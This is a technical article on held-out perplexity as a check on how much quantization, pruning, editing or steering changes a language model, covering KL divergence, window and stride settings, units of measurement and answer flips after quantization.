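# Held-out perplexity as a measure of how much an intervention changes a language model, and what it misses

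## What perplexity measures and what a change in it means

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts a text. It is low when the model gives high probability to the words the text actually contains. Researchers mostly use perplexity to compare models, but they also use it to check how much an intervention has changed a trained model. They might quantize the model (store its weights with fewer bits), prune it (delete some of the weights), edit a fact it has learned, or steer it by adding a vector to its internal activations while it runs. They compute perplexity on ordinary text before and after the intervention, usually on Wikipedia articles from a collection called WikiText. If perplexity barely changes, they take this as evidence that the intervention left the rest of the model unchanged.

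That inference is sometimes sound but sometimes fails badly, and the definition of perplexity explains much of the reason. Throughout, p is the source model before the intervention, q is the modified model, and D is the distribution of the text that both models score.

### Scoring a text

A language model takes a stretch of text, called the prefix, and gives a probability for every token that could come next. Tokens are words or fragments of words. In *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), an example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" a probability of 0.33 after the prefix "So long and thanks for". To write text, a program draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the prefix and runs the model again. In this process, called free-running generation, the model predicts every token after the first from a prefix that includes its own output.

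Scoring, by contrast, involves no sampling. If the text continues with "the", the score uses the probability the model gave that word, 0.33. The next prediction then starts from "So long and thanks for the", even though the model rated "all" as more likely. In this procedure, which researchers call teacher forcing, the model always predicts from the true preceding text, regardless of what it would have generated. The text should also be held out, meaning that nobody used it to train or modify the model.

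Perplexity is then the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, as in Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models*, a documentation page for a widely used software library:

PPL = exp( −(1/N) · Σ ln p(token i | prefix i) )

Take the sentence "The cat sat down", pretend that each word is one token, and let a model assign these (invented) probabilities:

| Token | Probability given the true prefix | Negative log |
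|---|---|---|
| The | 0.20 | 1.609 |
| cat | 0.05 | 2.996 |
| sat | 0.25 | 1.386 |
| down | 0.40 | 0.916 |

The last column adds up to 6.908. Dividing by four gives 1.727, and the exponential of 1.727 is 5.62, the perplexity. A model that spread its probability evenly over k options at every step would have a perplexity of exactly k, so we can think of 5.62 as the number of equally likely options the model was choosing between on average.

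If an intervention halves the probability of "down", to 0.20, perplexity rises to 6.69. The natural logarithm of the ratio, ln(6.69/5.62), is 0.173. This log-perplexity change is easier to work with because it is the average loss in log-probability per token. It is measured in nats, the unit of information for natural logarithms, and an increase of 0.01 nats per token raises perplexity by about 1%. If the same intervention also doubles the probability of "cat", to 0.10, perplexity returns exactly to its original value of 5.62, even though two of the four predictions have changed by a factor of two.

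Perplexity depends on how text is split into tokens, so scores from models with different tokenizers are not comparable. Most interventions leave the tokenizer unchanged, so tokenization doesn't distort a before-and-after comparison. The score also depends on how a long text is split into windows, because a model can use only a limited amount of preceding text.

Jelinek and colleagues proposed perplexity in 1977 to describe how hard a speech recognition task is, because vocabulary size is a poor measure of this. One of their tasks had a vocabulary of 1,000 words but a perplexity of only about 21 per word. In *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, Jelinek (2009) recalled that the IBM group defined perplexity as 2 to the power of the entropy. Rival projects were instead using a "branching factor", which he considered a false measure.

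### A difference between two distances

To relate a change in this number to how far q is from p, we need a measure of how far apart two distributions are. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p‖q), which is the average of ln(p/q) over outcomes drawn from p. It is zero when p and q are identical and positive otherwise.

On a long enough text, log-perplexity is the average of −ln q over tokens that come from D. Add and subtract ln D inside that average and it splits in two:

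ln PPL(q) = H(D) + KL(D‖q)

Here H(D) is the entropy of the text, the part that no model could predict however good it was. The same holds for p, with the same H(D). Subtracting one from the other gives the identity on which nearly everything later depends:

ln PPL(q) − ln PPL(p) = KL(D‖q) − KL(D‖p)

Nobody knows the entropy H(D) for English, so nobody can compute either divergence on the right by itself. Their difference is easy to measure because H(D) cancels.

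But look at what kind of difference it is. The right-hand side has a distance from the text to q and a distance from the text to p, and no distance from p to q anywhere. Two towns can each lie thirty miles from the capital and still be sixty miles apart. (KL is not a true distance, since KL(p‖q) and KL(q‖p) generally differ, but the picture is good enough here.)

Perplexity can stay the same even when a model's predictions change. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, which appear equally often in the text, so D = (0.5, 0.5). Let the source model be p = (0.7, 0.3) and the modified model be q = (0.3, 0.7). The log-perplexity of p is −0.5·ln 0.7 − 0.5·ln 0.3 = 0.780, and the log-perplexity of q is the sum of the same two terms in the other order. Both perplexities are therefore 2.18, although the two models disagree about which token is more likely and KL(p‖q) = 0.7·ln(0.7/0.3) + 0.3·ln(0.3/0.7)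 = 0.34 nats.

An intervention can also lower perplexity. If it had produced q = (0.5, 0.5), perplexity would have fallen from 2.18 to 2.00, meaning the modified model predicts this text better, even though q differs from p (KL(p‖q) is 0.08 nats). Conversely, fine-tuned models typically have higher perplexity even when people rate their output as better, according to *Perplexity*, the documentation for the scoring tool in llama.cpp, a popular open-source program for running language models.

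The perplexity change measures the distance from p to q only on text that p itself produced. Then D = p, so the term KL(D‖p) is zero and the log-perplexity change equals KL(p‖q). In the two-token example, text with 70% of the first token gives p a perplexity of 1.84 and q a perplexity of 2.58, and the log of the ratio is 0.34, which equals KL(p‖q).

*A KL Lens on Quantization* (Kong, Pandey et al., 2026) proves as a lemma that PPL(q) = PPL(p) · exp(KL(p‖q)) when the text is sampled from the source model p, and uses this to argue that KL should decide which layers of a model get more bits. A footnote adds that the formulas stay the same if the test set's distribution replaces p. That is true, but the source model then no longer appears in them. The KL term becomes the divergence from the text distribution to q, and PPL(p) becomes the perplexity of a perfect predictor of the text. A rise in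 perplexity on WikiText is therefore not the KL divergence from the source model to q.

### How the two compare on real models

A little rearranging shows when the two numbers should agree anyway. The log-perplexity change is the average of ln(p/q) over the *text's* tokens, and KL(p‖q) is the average of the same ratio over the *source model's* tokens. So, averaging over the prefixes of the scored text:

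log-perplexity change = KL(p‖q) + Σ (D − p) · ln(p/q)

The sum, taken over possible next tokens, depends on how the intervention's changes relate to the source model's errors. If q raised the probability of tokens that p had underrated, the sum is negative. If the intervention is noise unrelated to p's errors, the sum should be near zero, and perplexity is then a decent proxy for KL.

Both situations occur in real models. In the table below, the Llama 3 8B rows use figures from llama.cpp. The other rows use figures from *Model-Preserving Adaptive Rounding* (2025), which presents a quantization method built to keep KL low. All scores are on WikiText-2.

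| Source model and modified model | Log-perplexity change | KL divergence (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, one 16-bit format to another (BF16 to FP16) | +0.0004 | 0.000025 |
| Llama 3 8B, 16-bit to about 6-bit (q6_K) | +0.0035 | 0.0055 |
| Llama 3 8B, 16-bit to about 4-bit (q4_K_M) | +0.028 | 0.031 |
| Llama 3 8B, 16-bit to about 2-bit (q2_K) | +0.448 | 0.445 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, rounded with the standard LDLQ method | +0.039 | 0.038 |
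| Llama 2 7B compared with Llama 1 7B | +0.038 | 0.197 |
| Gemma 3 12B compared with Google's quantization-aware version | −0.038 | 0.089 |

For plain rounding at 4 bits and 2 bits, the change in perplexity works fairly well on average as a rough estimate of the KL divergence, because rounding errors behave roughly like noise.

The Llama 1 and Llama 2 pair does not fit the pattern. Meta pretrained the two models separately from scratch, so q is not a modified p. Their perplexities, 5.68 and 5.47, differ by about as much as those of Llama 3.1 before and after rounding, but the KL divergence is five times larger. Gemma is a more awkward case for anyone who checks interventions with perplexity. Google produced the low-precision version by training the model further with rounding applied (quantization-aware training). Perplexity fell from 7.85 to 7.56, and average accuracy on a set of standard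 benchmarks rose slightly, from 70.2 to 70.8. Quantization seems to have done no harm, but it changed the model more than a developer might infer from these scores. The KL divergence between this version and its source is 0.089 nats, larger than the divergence between the 4-bit Llama 3 and its source.

Whether 0.197 nats is a large divergence depends on which models are being compared. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) compares many pairs of models and finds a typical size for each kind of comparison. A divergence of 0.1 bits per byte of text is substantial between two snapshots of one model taken 1,000 training steps apart, but minor between models of different types. At roughly four bytes per token, 0.197 nats per token is about 0.07 bits per byte, which is small for two separately trained models but large for a model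 and a copy that is supposed to be unchanged.

In the BF16 row, by contrast, the perplexity change is about sixteen times larger than the KL, though both numbers are tiny. When the difference between p and q shrinks by a factor of ten, KL(p‖q) shrinks by a factor of about a hundred, but the sum in the formula above shrinks only by a factor of ten. For very small interventions, the sum can therefore be much larger in magnitude than the KL, and it can be positive or negative. So KL(p‖q) is neither a lower nor an upper bound on the perplexity change on ordinary text.

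### Which way the divergence runs

KL divergence is not symmetric, so one has to choose a direction, and the two directions penalise different damage. The forward direction, KL(p‖q), averages over what the source model p would produce, so it grows large when tokens that were likely under p have become unlikely under the modified model q. The reverse direction, KL(q‖p), averages over what q produces, so it grows large when q produces tokens that were very unlikely under p.

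Suppose the source model gives two continuations a probability of 0.5 each, and the intervention changes these to 0.99 and 0.01. The forward divergence is then 1.61 nats, while the reverse divergence is only 0.64 nats.

For the opposite kind of damage, suppose that at every step q takes 2% of its probability evenly from the sensible tokens and moves it to a garbage token to which p gave one chance in a million. The forward divergence is about 0.02 nats and the reverse about 0.18. Held-out perplexity behaves like the forward divergence here, because KL(D‖q) averages over tokens that the text contains, and the text never contains the garbage token. Each token in the text loses 2% of its probability, so perplexity rises by only about 2%, although a program that samples from q will print the garbage token once every fifty tokens on average.

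Kong and colleagues tested which direction of KL divergence better tracks the rise in perplexity. They took six models built wholly or partly from state-space layers (an alternative to the attention layers of a standard transformer), quantized one layer at a time to 8 bits, and ranked the layers by how much perplexity rose. They then compared this ranking with the one each divergence gave, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. The divergence they describe as penalising probability placed on tokens to which the original model assigns low probability, which is KL(q‖p), averaged 0.79. They report about −0.14 for the opposite direction, and attribute the gap to quantization mostly adding improbable tokens and seldom losing probable ones.

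This result is strange, and the explanation is hard to accept because their own lemma ties perplexity to KL(p‖q), the direction that did badly. The two directions are also nearly equal when q is close to p, and rounding a single layer to 8 bits is a small change. The wide gap may come more from how they computed the divergences than from quantization.

Such errors certainly occur. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) examines what happens when standard software computes KL in low numerical precision. In one test on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, a calculation in the 16-bit BF16 format picked the wrong layers for four of the eight places in a mixed-precision scheme, and the resulting model had a true KL 9.8% higher on separate evaluation text. At 4 bits, where the divergence from a single layer is about a hundred times larger, misordered layers were rare.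 Perplexity gave no warning of the mistake: it differed by −0.009, against a starting value of 11.66, so by that measure the worse choice looked very slightly better. (In fairness to perplexity, 9.8% of a small divergence is a smaller one still.)

### Why researchers use it anyway

Despite these limits, people use perplexity mostly because it takes little effort and compute to measure. It needs no labels, questions with known answers or human judges, and any text will do. Under teacher forcing the whole text is available from the start, so the model can score every token of a window in a single forward pass (one run through the network). Generation needs a separate pass for each new token, because the model must produce each token before it can predict the next.

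Lin and Sun (2026), in *PRISM*, compared the time taken by teacher forcing and by generation, using the same model and graphics card on 256 prompts from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Scoring the reference answers under teacher forcing took 8.9 seconds. Generating answers by greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, took 556.7 seconds, at least 62.6 times as long. They give the ratio as a lower bound because 34 answers were cut off at the limit of 1,024 tokens, and a higher limit would have added time.

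The ratio compares whole checks. The model wrote 53,457 tokens in the slow condition and scored 26,341 in the fast one, so the advantage per token is closer to thirtyfold. Lin and Sun defend the larger figure by arguing that a GSM8K score requires the model to write out its working, however long that is. That seems fair for someone deciding which check to run. But perplexity has this advantage only over benchmarks that require generation. A multiple-choice benchmark that compares the probabilities of the listed answers also takes one pass, so perplexity has no such advantage over it.

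Scoring is also deterministic. The same weights, text and settings give the same number, apart from small differences in floating-point arithmetic between machines. (Greedy decoding shares this property. Sampling does not, unless one fixes the random seed.)

The difference in perplexity between two models also has low variance when both are scored on the same tokens. llama.cpp reports a perplexity of about 6.23 for Llama 3 8B at 16 bits and 6.25 for the 6-bit version, each with an uncertainty of about 0.038. These values would be indistinguishable if the measurements were independent. However, a token that is hard for one model is almost always hard for the other, so most of the uncertainty cancels in the difference, which is 0.022 with an uncertainty of 0.002. A change of a third of one percent is therefore clearly detectable on WikiText-2.

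Measuring a change in perplexity reliably requires enough text. Lin and Sun ranked a dozen variants of Llama 3.1 8B, most of them quantized, by the size of their change in teacher-forced loss on 512 question-and-answer sequences per benchmark. When they repeated the ranking with only eight sequences, its rank correlation with the original was 0.80. With 128 sequences, the correlation reached 0.93. On multiple-choice questions, eight sequences contain only about eight scored tokens, so the instability is not surprising. The usual WikiText test set is far larger than that.

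KL(p‖q) on the same text would measure the distance between the models more directly, and it also takes only forward passes, but it can require much more storage. Perplexity needs one probability per token from each model, whereas KL needs the source model's whole distribution over the vocabulary at every position. A program that does not run both models side by side has to save those distributions to disk. According to llama.cpp, the file for the WikiText-2 test set is 11 GiB for Llama 2 and 37 GiB for Llama 3.

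## One model, several perplexities: window length and stride

Two people can score the same model on the same text and report different perplexities if they split the text into windows differently. GPT-2's window holds at most 1,024 tokens, but its tokenizer turns the WikiText-2 test set into about 288,000, so a scoring program has to split the text. How it does so determines how much context the model has for each prediction.

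### Disjoint and overlapping windows

The simplest way is to use disjoint windows. The program cuts the text into consecutive stretches of 1,024 tokens and runs the model once on each, so the model predicts every token from the earlier tokens in the same stretch only. The first token of a stretch has no preceding tokens and the last has 1,023, so the mean is about 512. (Some programs skip the first token of each window, since the model has nothing to predict it from.)

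Splitting a text into windows that don't overlap wastes context the model could have used. The forum thread that announced Hugging Face's page on perplexity, titled *Guide*, gives the example "Hugging Face is a startup based in New York City and Paris", scored with a window of six words. The first window ends at "based". The model then has to predict "in" with no context, although the five words before it would have fit in the window, and "New" from "in" alone.

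Overlapping windows fix most of this. The program moves the window forward by a stride shorter than the window, and scores only the tokens that it has not scored already. With a window of 1,024 and a stride of 512, it works as follows:

1. Run the model on tokens 1 to 1,024 and score all of them.
2. Run it on tokens 513 to 1,536, but score only tokens 1,025 to 1,536. The other half of the window serves as context.
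3. Run it on tokens 1,025 to 2,048, score only tokens 1,537 to 2,048, and continue like this to the end.

Every token still counts exactly once. After the first window, each scored token has between 512 and 1,023 preceding tokens, with a mean of about 767. Overlapping the windows takes roughly twice as many forward passes.

With a stride of 1, every token after the first window gets the longest context the model can handle, but each one needs a separate pass. In an example from *Train Short, Test Long* (2021), a model with a window of four words scores an eight-word text in two passes with disjoint windows and in five with a stride of 1. GPT-2 on WikiText-2 would need 281 passes with disjoint windows and nearly 287,000 with a stride of 1. A stride of half the window is a common compromise, and ppllm, a small package for computing perplexity, uses it by default.

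### What the stride did to GPT-2

Hugging Face tested both methods on WikiText-2 with GPT-2 Large, which has about 760 million parameters, and got a perplexity of 19.44 with disjoint windows and 16.44 with a stride of 512. That is a difference in log-perplexity of 0.168 nats per token for the same, unmodified model. Storing Llama 3 8B in about 4 bits per weight raised log-perplexity by 0.028 nats per token, a sixth as much.

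The gap comes entirely from tokens in the first half of each disjoint window, which gain 512 tokens of context. Tokens in the second half (1,537 to 2,048, for instance) have the same prefix under both methods, so their probabilities don't change. The first-half tokens must therefore improve by about 0.34 nats on average to move the overall mean by 0.168.

An earlier version of the page gave 19.64 and 16.53 for the same model, text and strides. Hugging Face's original code added up the loss over all the windows but divided it by the position where the last window started, which is slightly less than the number of tokens. It also counted the last, shorter window as a full one. At a stride of 1,024, it therefore divided 281 windows' worth of loss by 280 windows' worth of tokens. These errors would raise 19.44 to about 19.65 and, at a stride of 512, 16.44 to about 16.52, so they almost certainly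 explain the old figures.

In the *Guide* thread, the page's author acknowledged both errors. A later correction, Hugging Face's *Fix incorrect size of input for 1st strided window length*, replaced 16.53 with 16.44 but left 19.64 unchanged, so for a while the two published numbers apparently came from different versions of the code. At a stride of 1,024, the mistake changes log-perplexity by about 0.01 nats, which is three times the increase from storing Llama 3 8B in 6 bits.

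### The penalty on early tokens

Press, Smith and Lewis (2020), in *Shortformer*, called this penalty on tokens near the start of a window the "early token curse". They asked why language models that train and run on longer inputs get lower perplexity. The models may make good use of distant text, or there may simply be fewer tokens near the start of a window because the text is split into fewer windows. With windows of 1,024 tokens, about 94% of tokens have more than 64 tokens before them, compared with about half with windows of 128.

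To separate the two explanations, they trained the same architecture on WikiText-103, a larger Wikipedia collection, with window lengths from 32 to 3,072. They then scored each model both with disjoint windows and with a stride of 1.

| Window length in training and scoring | Perplexity, disjoint windows | Perplexity, stride 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 35.37 | 24.98 |
| 128 | 23.81 | 19.76 |
| 512 | 20.10 | 18.41 |
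| 1,024 | 19.11 | 17.97 |
| 1,536 | 19.05 | 18.14 |
| 3,072 | 18.65 | 17.92 |

With disjoint windows, the 3,072-token model beats the 1,024-token model by 0.024 nats. With a stride of 1, the gap shrinks to 0.003, so nearly all of the apparent benefit of the longer window came from having fewer early tokens. The 1,024-token and 1,536-token models also switch rank, but differences this small could be chance, since the perplexity of the 3,072-token model has a standard deviation of 0.24. ALiBi is a method that lets a model run on longer inputs than it trained on. *Train Short, Test Long* found that its lower perplexity on longer inputs was also largely explained by fewer early tokens.

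A very small stride is rarely worth the time. The 3,072-token model processed 14,700 tokens per second with disjoint windows and 5 per second with a stride of 1. A stride of 512 gave the same perplexity as a stride of 1, at 2,500 tokens per second.

GPT-2's penalty was much larger than the one Press and colleagues measured. Their 1,024-token model improved by only 0.06 nats when the stride was reduced to 1, while GPT-2 improved by 0.168 nats at a stride of 512. One likely reason is that their models trained on Wikipedia articles in the WikiText format, whereas OpenAI removed Wikipedia from GPT-2's training data, so GPT-2 has to infer the format from the text before each token. If so, the penalty depends on both the model and the text, and no fixed correction can account for it.

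The Language Model Evaluation Harness, a widely used testing program, uses disjoint windows anyway. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024), which documents the program, argues that overlapping windows can multiply the computation by the ratio of window length to stride, and that the share of tokens near the start of a window shrinks as windows get longer. This is reasonable for models that accept many thousands of tokens, provided that people score them with long windows.

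### When "sliding" raises perplexity

The two studies above agree that overlapping windows, also called sliding windows, lower perplexity. *Rethinking Perplexity* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) seems to find the opposite. Its evaluation framework, LengthBenchmark, scores models on inputs of 1,024 to 8,192 tokens from C4, a collection of web pages. The "non-sliding" method gives the model the whole input at once, while the "sliding" method gives it a window of 1,024 tokens at a time.

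| Model | Non-sliding, 1,024 | Non-sliding, 2,048 | Non-sliding, 4,096 | Non-sliding, 8,192 | Sliding, any length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.81 | 12.94 | 12.08 | 11.24 | 13.97 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 15.73 | 14.65 | 13.89 | 12.93 | 15.71 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 13.07 | 12.23 | 11.22 | 10.31 | 13.05 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 10.17 | 9.55 | 8.83 | 8.16 | 10.12 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 10.06 | 9.44 | 8.71 | 8.05 | 10.09 |

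The two results don't conflict, because they compare sliding with different alternatives. Hugging Face compared two ways of moving a 1,024-token window over a long text, and sliding gave the model more context than the other method. LengthBenchmark compares a sliding 1,024-token window with the uncut input, so sliding gives the model less context. In both cases, perplexity was lower when the model had more context.

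The term "sliding-window perplexity" also covers different algorithms. Cheng and colleagues' formula moves the window one token at a time, but averages the loss over every token in each window instead of only the new one. Almost every token therefore counts 1,024 times, with anything from 0 to 1,023 tokens before it. The average context is about 512 tokens, the same as with disjoint windows, so this kind of sliding doesn't reduce the penalty on early tokens. That fits the table, in which the sliding score is always close to the non-sliding score at 1,024. Cheng and colleagues also cite the Evaluation Harness as a program that uses overlapping windows, but according to *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, it uses disjoint ones.

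The absolute perplexities in this table need some care to interpret. The 3-billion-parameter Llama has higher perplexity than the 1-billion-parameter one at every length and predicts the next token correctly less often. Larger models in a family nearly always predict ordinary text better, so something other than size probably differs between the two runs, perhaps the model version or the text sample. The paper does not discuss the discrepancy.

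The steady fall in loss with length is also odd. Each doubling of the input lowers the 1B model's loss by 0.065 to 0.072 nats, with no sign of slowing, whereas in *Shortformer* the benefit shrank with nearly every increase in length. Cheng and colleagues do not state whether they scored the same tokens at every length. If their longer inputs came from longer web pages, the text itself may have been easier to predict.

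Two earlier studies avoid this ambiguity. *Dissecting Transformer Length Extrapolation via the Lens of Receptive Field Analysis* (2022) scores only the last token of each of 1,000 text segments, while varying how many of the preceding tokens the model receives. Because the scored tokens stay the same, any change in perplexity must come from the context. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text* (2024) scores whole documents but keeps the stride tiny compared with the window, from 10 tokens for a window of about 2,000 to 400 for a window of about 64,000. After the first window, all tokens scored with a given window length therefore have the same amount of context to within 1%.

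### Scoring only half the text

llama.cpp deals with early tokens in yet another way. By default it cuts the text into disjoint chunks of 512 tokens, runs the model on each, and ignores the predictions for the first half of the chunk. The tokens it does score have between 257 and 511 tokens before them. This takes no more passes than plain disjoint windows, but about half of the test set never enters the score. The program also drops any tokens left over after the last full chunk.

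For a long time the program's users could not explain why its perplexities were higher than everyone else's. LLaMA 7B scored about 5.91 in llama.cpp, while the figure that people usually quoted was 5.68. Many suspected the tokenizer. ikawrakow (2023), one of the program's developers, traced most of the gap to the windows by adding an option for overlapping ones:

| Method | Perplexity of LLaMA 7B | Time in seconds |
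|---|---|---|
| Default (second half of each chunk) | 5.9066 | 195 |
| Stride 512 | 5.7668 | 347 |
| Stride 256 | 5.7291 | 598 |
| Stride 128 | 5.7226 | 1,100 |

In the last three rows, the option lengthens each window by half the stride and scores the tokens at the window's end, so a stride of 512 gives scored tokens roughly 256 to 768 preceding tokens, and a stride of 128 gives them roughly 448 to 576. The mean is about 512 either way. Perplexity still falls by 0.008 nats, because shortening a token's context from 512 tokens to 256 raises its loss more than lengthening the context from 512 to 768 lowers it. The average context length is therefore not enough to reproduce a score.

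ikawrakow doubted that smaller strides would ever bring the score down to 5.68, and suspected some further difference in the implementation. A simpler explanation is that 5.68 is the value quantization papers usually report with disjoint windows of 2,048 tokens, four times the length of llama.cpp's chunks.

Programs also differ in how they begin a window. Many models train on text that opens with a special start-of-text token, on which attention heads often place much of their weight. A program can put this token at the start of every window, only at the start of each document, or nowhere. llama.cpp began adding it to every chunk with a change titled *llama : require first token to be BOS*. After this change, the perplexity of the 16-bit LLaMA 7B fell from 5.9565 to 5.9066, while that of the 13-billion-parameter version rose slightly, from 5.2455 to 5.2543. The new token replaces the first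 token of the chunk, which is never scored, and although it is at least 257 places before any scored token, it apparently changed the 7B model's log-perplexity by 0.008 nats.

### Do the settings cancel out?

Researchers who test an intervention care about the change in perplexity, not its level. If they score p and q with the same settings, perhaps the choice of settings doesn't matter.

We can work out when this is true. Let w(c) be the share of scored tokens that have c tokens before them, and let Δ(c) be the average loss that the intervention adds to such tokens. Then:

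log-perplexity change = Σ w(c) · Δ(c)

The window and stride determine w but don't affect Δ. If the intervention raises the loss equally at every context length, Δ is constant and the measured change is the same for any window and stride. Otherwise, it depends on both settings. Suppose an intervention adds 0.5 nats to the loss on every token with fewer than 64 tokens before it and does nothing to the rest. With disjoint windows of 1,024, such tokens make up 6.25% of the text and the measured change is 0.031 nats. With a stride of 512, the change is practically zero, since such tokens are scored only in the first window. If an intervention only hurts predictions that draw on text more than 1,024 tokens back, the damage won't show up with a window of 1,024, whatever the stride.

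The quantized models in LengthBenchmark give a rough test on real data. Cheng and colleagues compressed Llama 3.2 1B with several methods and give perplexities at 1,024 and 8,192 tokens: 15.2 and 12.6 for AWQ at 4 bits, 16.4 and 13.8 for HQQ at 4 bits, and 14.0 and 11.4 for SmoothQuant. They do not state which protocol or text these figures use. But the sliding scores of the original models stay constant with length and these fall, so they must be non-sliding. SmoothQuant's next-token accuracy (45.2% and 49.0%) is also just below the original model's non-sliding accuracy (45.5% and 49.3%), as one would expect if the text is the same. On that assumption, we can subtract the original model's 13.81 and 11.24:

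| Method | Added perplexity at 1,024 | Added perplexity at 8,192 | Log-perplexity change at 1,024 | Log-perplexity change at 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWQ, 4-bit | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.096 | 0.114 |
| HQQ, 4-bit | 2.6 | 2.6 | 0.172 | 0.205 |
| SmoothQuant | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.014 | 0.014 |

In nats per token, the increase in loss from AWQ and HQQ is about a fifth larger at the window length where the baseline perplexity is 11.24 than at the one where it is 13.81. Subtracting perplexities hides this difference, because the gap is 1.4 points at both lengths even though 1.4 is a larger share of 11.24. Rounding in the published figures is too small to explain the growth. SmoothQuant shows no growth, although rounding could hide a small one.

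Quantizing weights to 4 bits may make a model worse at using distant text. But if the 8,192-token inputs contain different text from the 1,024-token inputs, that difference could explain the result instead. Either way, the 0.10-nat increase in loss from AWQ applies to 1,024-token inputs.

*llama : require first token to be BOS* provides a second test, listing scores for quantized models before and after the start-of-text token was required as the first token. For LLaMA 7B in a 4-bit format called Q4_0, the gap to the 16-bit model was 0.042 nats both times, so the setting did not affect this comparison. For the 5-bit format Q5_0, the gap rose from 0.010 to 0.013 nats, a tiny absolute change that makes the format's measured effect about 40% larger. In the 13B model, both gaps stayed almost the same.

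So using the same settings for both models removes most of the settings' effect on the comparison, and this works best when the intervention raises perplexity by much more than the settings shift it. Comparing scores measured under different settings is much less reliable. Another 5-bit format, Q5_1, scored 5.9481 with the start-of-text token, and the 16-bit model scored 5.9565 without it. Anyone who took one number from each version of the table would conclude that quantization had improved the model.

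### Per token, per word or per byte

Hugging Face's documentation page describes its perplexity of 19.44 as about the same as the 19.93 in the GPT-2 paper, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019). The match is largely a coincidence, because the numbers use different units. Hugging Face divides the total loss by the number of tokens, while Radford and colleagues divided it by the number of units customary for each dataset, which are words for WikiText-2.

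Converting between the two is simple. The total loss is the same, so

ln PPL per word = (tokens ÷ words) · ln PPL per token

GPT-2's tokenizer produces about 1.2 tokens per word on this text, so a perplexity of 19.44 per token is about 35 per word, and 16.44 is about 29. Radford and colleagues got well below both per-word figures, partly by using reversible rules to remove artefacts of WikiText, such as spaces around punctuation, that were rare in GPT-2's training data. This lowered perplexity by 2.5 to 5 points.

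Perplexity also depends on the edition of the text. The same model has a reported perplexity of 19.93 on WikiText-2 and 22.05 on WikiText-103, although the two collections share their test articles. This is probably because the standard edition of WikiText-2 replaces more of the rare words with a single marker for unknown words, which is easier to predict than the words themselves.

Dividing the total loss by the number of words or bytes, rather than tokens, makes scores comparable between models with different tokenizers. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* describes perplexity per word, perplexity per byte, and bits per byte (the total loss in bits divided by the length of the text in bytes). The Evaluation Harness reports all three. If an intervention leaves the tokenizer alone, the choice of unit can't change which of two modified models looks better,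 because changing the unit multiplies every log-perplexity by the same factor. But it does change the size of the effect. A rise of 0.028 nats per token is about 0.034 nats per word, so an intervention could be within a 3% limit on the rise in perplexity per token but exceed the same limit per word.

### What to report

*Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* asks researchers to publish their evaluation code, along with the settings behind any perplexity score. When the code is not available, a reader needs at least the following to reproduce a perplexity change or compare it with another one:

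- The text, including its edition (raw or with rare words replaced), any clean-up, and whether the program scores documents separately. Hugging Face's example joins the whole test set into one stream, so the first words of an article have the end of another article as their context.
- The window length and the stride, in tokens.
- Which tokens in each window count towards the score, and what happens to the piece left over at the end.
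- Whether there is a start-of-text token, whether it opens every window or only each document, and whether it replaces a token or comes before it.
- The tokenizer, and whether the average is per token, per word or per byte.
- The name and version of the scoring program.
- The source model's perplexity, measured in the same way by the same program.

The last item matters even though published perplexities exist for every popular model. The llama.cpp documentation, for example, warns that its perplexities are not directly comparable with those of other projects. For LLaMA 7B, the difference between llama.cpp's 5.91 and the usual 5.68 is 0.039 nats, which is as large as the increase caused by the standard LDLQ rounding method in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

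## Quantized models whose answers change while the average holds

Most released models store each weight as a 16-bit number. Quantization replaces these numbers with shorter codes, usually 2 to 8 bits long, so that the model fits into less memory. In the simplest method, round-to-nearest, a program takes a group of neighbouring weights, spaces levels evenly from the smallest to the largest, and moves each weight to the nearest level. With 4 bits there are 16 levels, so if a group runs from −0.30 to 0.45, the levels are 0.05 apart and a weight of 0.12 becomes 0.10. The program must also store the positions of each group's levels, which takes extra space. *One Model, Two Precisions* (Khan and T, 2026) simulated a version with groups of 128 weights, in which each "4-bit" weight takes up 4.25 bits. More elaborate methods use sample text to find a rounding that changes the model's behaviour less,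 and some also round the activations.

Rounding changes nearly every weight by a little, so it can change nearly every prediction by a little.

### The same accuracy from different answers

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, show that quantization can change a model's answers while its benchmark accuracy stays about the same. They quantized five chat models (Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and Yi with 6 and 34 billion) with six schemes, three at 8 bits and three at 4 bits, and tested them on seven tasks: MMLU, HellaSwag, LAMBADA, PIQA, Winogrande, ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge. Accuracy mostly stayed within 2 percentage points of the original model's. They also counted flips, the answers that went from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

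| Model and scheme, on MMLU | Accuracy change (points) | Flips | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, SmoothQuant 8-bit | −2.36 | 13.6% | 8.0% | 5.6% |
| Llama 2 13B, GPTQ 4-bit | −0.14 | 6.5% | 3.3% | 3.2% |
| Llama 2 70B, bitsandbytes 4-bit | −0.78 | 5.7% | 3.2% | 2.4% |
| Yi 6B, bitsandbytes 8-bit | 0.00 | 3.6% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Llama 2 7B, GPTQ 8-bit | +0.08 | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

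(The last two columns follow from the two before them, because flips are the sum of the two kinds of change and the accuracy change is their difference.)

Llama 2 13B is a better example of a hidden change than the model with the highest flip rate, 13.6%, which also lost the most accuracy on MMLU. Llama 2 13B's accuracy moved by 0.14 points, yet its answers to about one question in fifteen changed between right and wrong. This count leaves out changes from one wrong answer to another, which would raise it by 20–40% on multiple-choice tasks. Only the 8-bit GPTQ scheme kept flips below 1.5% on every model and task.

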